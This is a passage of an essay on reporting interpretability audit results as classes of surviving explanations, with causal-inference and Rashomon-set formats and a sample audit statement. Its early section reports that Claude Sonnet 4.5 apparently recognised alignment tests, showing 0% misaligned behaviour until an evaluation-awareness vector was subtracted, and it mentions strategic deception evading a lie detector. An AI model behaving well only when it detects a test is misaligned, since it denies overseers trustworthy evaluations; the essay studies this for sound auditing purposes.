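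Claims about mechanism can be harder to word in an actual audit. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in 2025, describes part of Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. Researchers suspected that the model had learned to recognise tests, so they took a steering vector for "evaluation awareness", a direction associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

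Google DeepMind explains the 8% by saying that the model was "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass" and that the experiment revealed its misalignment. Another explanation is that subtracting the vector disturbed something else and caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size, as a control, could help separate the two explanations. Without a control, the safest wording is that subtracting this vector raised the measured rate from 0% to about 8%.

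One audit, described by another company, can't establish what auditors usually do. But like the research papers, it gives a clear measurement and only one of the mechanisms that could explain it.

### How much identification a task needs

Joshi and colleagues don't ask for a unique explanation in every case. They propose that different tasks need different equivalence classes:

| Task | Weakest class proposed | What may stay unresolved |
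|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two groups | Affine | Linear mixing of all the concepts |
| Steering a model's behaviour | Blockwise | Mixing within one concept's own subspace |
| Editing a piece of knowledge | Elementwise | Only the order and scaling of single concepts |

Suppose a method returns c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂ instead of sentiment c₁ and topic c₂. Changing either coordinate alone changes both sentiment and topic, so neither can steer sentiment by itself. A linear classifier can still detect sentiment, because half the sum of the two coordinates is c₁. If sentiment occupies several coordinates, mixing them with each other doesn't harm steering, because the whole group moves together. However, editing one fact without changing related facts requires a separate coordinate for that fact.

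The table is a proposal, and Joshi and colleagues list finding the weakest class that works in practice as an open research question. The entry for sorting seems optimistic if the classifier has to work on new kinds of data. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders (which split activations into features) that fail when the distribution of inputs changes.

The idea applies well to abstractions. Someone who only wants to forecast decisions on applications like those on file can use any of the four surviving abstractions. A regulator who suspects that the network penalises poor postcodes needs a narrower class, but not necessarily a single abstraction. If the network refuses a high-income applicant with a poor postcode and no default, "postcode" and "both" survive, and the postcode matters in either case. To show that the network does not penalise poor postcodes, the auditor would have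 to narrow the class to "income" alone.

### The case for reporting one abstraction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team would object that this is the wrong thing to worry about. They no longer aim for near-complete reverse-engineering, which still seems far out of reach, partly because self-repair keeps causal interventions from giving clean results. They recommend choosing a larger goal, finding a proxy task that measures progress towards it, and starting with the simplest method that might work.

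They argue that one abstraction that works is enough, and that an auditor's time is better spent on the next problem. Their motivating example is the audit of Sonnet 4.5. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than the sparse autoencoder features that the field had worked on for years. The researchers understood the model very incompletely, but they repaired a test that had stopped working. If they had first tried to separate every rival explanation, they would probably have finished long after the release.

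The argument is convincing about priorities and is consistent with stopping an audit once the surviving explanations agree on everything that matters. But it doesn't support naming a single mechanism. The useful finding was that subtracting the vector raised the rate. That is true under every explanation that fits the experiment, so the researchers could have reported it without choosing one.

A choice becomes risky when people rely on it for something the proxy task didn't test. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception, so the benchmark result fits both "detects admissions"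 and "detects deception". Google DeepMind's remedy is to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal and to test on different distributions. This amounts to looking for an intervention on which the remaining explanations disagree, so the two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests.

A more philosophical defence is that a network has one true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the ur-explanation, the idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. If an ur-explanation exists, a list of incompatible alternatives looks unfinished.

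When the abstractions that survive an audit are rivals, one of them is true, but that alone doesn't show which. The proposed measure of faithfulness won't always identify it either, because the measure depends on the choice of alignment map. Audits are often left unfinished, and a report ought to show where.

A good rule for choosing among the surviving abstractions might remove the problem. Scientists regularly choose between theories that fit the same data, and physics papers don't list every more complicated theory that would also fit. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the properties that should guide such choices, which they call explanatory virtues, and argue that these are reliable signs of truth. If so, an auditor who picks the surviving abstraction that best satisfies them would do better than guessing.

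Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but they describe three main measures of it, which may rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is the length of its description, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. For example, an explanation with two variables and a table of a thousand arbitrary entries is more parsimonious than one with six variables and a one-line rule for each, but it is less concise.

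In the loan example, preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both" and "either" but doesn't settle whether the rule is "income" or "postcode", which is what the regulator cares about. Besides, the network may have learned "both". Its training data didn't favour the shorter rule, and whether training favours short rules anyway is an empirical question.

Another virtue on their list is more useful here. The physicist David Deutsch recommends explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that one can't change their details without spoiling them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalise this by asking whether small edits to an explanation E can improve the score

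$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

where Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the data and k(E) is its complexity. Replacing "income" with "postcode" leaves both terms unchanged. The score can't pick a winner, but the tie warns the auditor that the explanation is easy to vary. They also value fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made. Measuring it means running new tests, and an auditor who does so is narrowing the class in the ordinary way.

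An auditor can therefore use virtues to decide which survivor to present first, as long as the report gives the rule and lists what the other survivors predict. Méloux and colleagues note that people prefer a single coherent story and find unresolved alternatives uncomfortable. A readable representative helps with that, and it does no harm if the reader knows which parts of it could be different.

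The last objection is that a large class takes too long to read. Nobody will read all 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network, which is a good reason not to print every member of a class that size. But a large class can sometimes be summarized briefly. An essential graph, for example, can represent millions of causal graphs and fit on half a page.

### Formats for reporting a class

The simplest format lists the claims that all the surviving abstractions share. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes how researchers have done this for prediction models. They keep a statement that one variable matters more than another only if it holds in every sufficiently accurate model. The statements they keep form a partial order, which might rank age above income and leave postcode unranked. Much of a single averaged ranking does not hold across all of these models.

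An abstraction may describe only part of a network, so a list of the claims that all survivors imply can omit true ones. In the equality network, "left equality" doesn't cover the second pair, so the list would omit "the network compares the second pair", although this is true and no survivor contradicts it. It's better to list the predictions that at least one survivor implies and none contradicts, and to mark those that some survivors don't cover. The list can also be nearly empty if the auditor allows every possible alignment map, because the survivors may then agree only on the network's outputs.

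When the survivors have the same variables, the auditor can report a truth table with blanks, as in the earlier AND example. For the loan network, the table for h has two blanks, one for each untested combination of income and postcode. Any condition that links the blanks has to appear next to the table. The format works less well for circuits. The auditor could draw the edges shared by every known circuit as solid lines and the rest as dashed ones, but for Chen and colleagues' 20 searches on GPT-2, the diagram would have 11 solid lines and more than 7,000 dashed ones. A reader also couldn't tell which dashed lines belong to the same circuit.

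Many readers care less about the structure than about what would happen if something changed. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, designed a format for reporting such effects. They wanted to know which genes affect vitamin B₂ production in a bacterium but had only observational data. Their method, IDA, estimates the essential graph, computes a gene's effect separately in each graph of the class, and reports all the values. With normally distributed data, the effect in a given graph is the gene's coefficient in a regression of the response on that gene and its parents.

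In the three-variable example from the discussion of Markov equivalence, changing X from 0 to 1 raises the probability that Z = 1 by 0.48 in the chain X→Y→Z and has no effect in the fork or the reverse chain. The report therefore lists all three effects, {0.48, 0, 0}. If every value were positive, X would certainly have a positive effect. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the effect, and here it is 0, so X may have no effect.

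Computing every graph becomes infeasible beyond about ten variables, so Maathuis and colleagues also give a faster version that considers only the possible sets of parents of the variable in question. They prove that it finds the same distinct values, here 0.48 and 0, but it doesn't show that 0 comes from two of the three graphs. Wienöbst and colleagues present recovering such counts as an application of their counting algorithm, since all graphs that give a variable the same parents also give it the same effect. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) notes that the faster version doesn't work for setting several variables at once. *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) shows that, when effects are estimated from a sample, it can also return more values than there are possible effects.

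An auditor can apply the same idea without estimation, because each abstraction gives exact predictions. The next table shows how much the approval rate would rise if all applicants moved from a poor to a good postcode, or from a low to a high income, while the other attribute stayed the same. It covers applicants without a past default, half of whom are assumed to have high incomes.

| What h stands for | Effect of postcode | Effect of income |
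|---|---|---|
| Income is high | 0 points | 100 points |
| Postcode is good | 100 points | 0 points |
| Both | 50 points | 50 points |
| Either | 50 points | 50 points |

The range for each effect is 0 to 100 points. These ranges are accurate but leave out that the two effects always add up to 100, so they can't both be small. Maathuis and colleagues point out the same loss when effects are listed separately for each gene, because the lists don't show which effects come from the same graph. The number of times a value appears isn't a probability. Two of the four abstractions predict 50 points, but the auditor has no evidence that 50 is more likely than 0, and a search that returned relabelled copies of one abstraction would change the counts.

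Reporting an average is worse, because it can match none of the surviving explanations. If only "income" and "postcode" had survived, the average effect of the postcode would be 50 points, which neither explanation predicts. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* recommends checking whether the explanations cluster around a single one before summarising them as variation around it.

Statisticians have used ranges in a similar way for sets of equally good prediction models, known as Rashomon sets after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model f relies on a variable by scrambling that variable's values across people:

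$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{expected loss with the variable scrambled}}{\text{expected loss without scrambling}}$$

A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and 2 means its loss doubles. They then report the lowest and highest values among all models in a chosen family whose loss is close to that of a reference model.

They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they studied models that predict its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a loss at most about 10% above the reference model's.

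| Variables | Reference model | Range over all good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

An analyst who reported only the reference model would conclude that race and sex hardly matter, but some models that predict almost as well rely on them considerably more. Because the two ranges don't overlap, every good model in the family relies more on age, prior offences and the charge than on race and sex. This conclusion is less certain once sampling error is included, because the confidence intervals do overlap, extending up to 1.73 for race and sex and down to 1.62 for the other variables.

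To apply the ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one good model in their family relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. In simulations, their intervals were about two to four times as wide as those of a standard method, but they stayed reliable when the family of models was moderately wrong and the standard method began to fail. Both methods failed when the family was badly wrong. Fisher and colleagues left computing the ranges for neural networks as an open problem.

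An auditor should borrow this format, keeping in mind that a Rashomon set contains different models that fit the same data, whereas an equivalence class of abstractions contains different explanations of one model. An auditor who has the loan network can directly measure its reliance on postcodes by scrambling them. Scrambling would narrow the class as well as describe it, because it would create the combinations of income and postcode that are missing from the files.

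*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps the full list of importances for each good model in a Rashomon set, which preserves trade-offs like the one between income and postcode. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) finds that existing importance measures over these sets are unstable, so an auditor who reports a range should repeat the analysis with new samples and check whether the range changes.

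*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, because another training run could produce an equally good model with different internals. Its method narrows the set during training by fixing a library of concepts in advance and forcing every model to build its output from them. This would give auditors a common set of variables, though they would still have to find out how the network computes each one. For ordinary models, an explanation applies to one set of weights and may not hold after retraining.

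The remaining format is a sample of members, which gives the reader complete abstractions to reason with. Repeated searches for abstractions don't give a fair sample, unlike Clique-Picking for causal graphs, so it's safer to choose examples that disagree than to present them as typical. "Income" and "postcode" disagree about both untested kinds of applicant, so the reader learns more from seeing these two than from seeing "income" and "both".

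### A sample audit statement

A short statement can combine these formats. The example below is for the loan network, and its figure of 200 swaps is invented.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model | Loan network, version 4.1. Retraining makes this statement invalid. |
| Question | What does the inner unit h stand for, and how do income, postcode and past defaults affect the decision? |
| Candidates | Abstractions in which h is on or off, depends only on income and postcode, and leads to approval when the applicant has never defaulted. We did not consider routes that bypass h. |
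| Tests | Swaps of h between applications on file. In these files, income and postcode always agree. |
| Random checks | 200 further swaps of the same kind, with no contradictions. If the survivors were wrong about more than 1.5% of such swaps, we would have found an error with at least 95% probability. |
| Survivors | Four: h stands for high income, good postcode, both, or either. |
| All survivors agree | A past default leads to refusal. Without one, the network approves a high income with a good postcode and refuses a low income with a poor one. |
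| Survivors disagree | Applicants without a past default whose income and postcode do not match. A better postcode could raise the approval rate by anything from 0 to 100 points. The effects of postcode and income add up to 100 points. |
| Next test | Submit one application with a high income and a poor postcode, and one with a low income and a good postcode, both without defaults. If one of the four survivors is right, the results will identify it. |

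Joshi and colleagues' checklist covers some of the same points. Researchers using it report the estimand, the rungs of the method and the claim, the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the variations they tried, and the scope of the result. Its sample answer about alternatives is that other circuits may achieve the same effect. This warning is useful, but it would be more useful if it also included the predictions on which the alternatives differ and the test that would separate them.

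For a language model, the auditor usually can't list all the survivors. In the entry on survivors, the auditor would give the number of searches, the abstractions or circuits found and how much these overlap, and would add that others may exist. The entry on agreement would cover only the abstractions found so far, so the auditor might have to remove claims from it after a new search.
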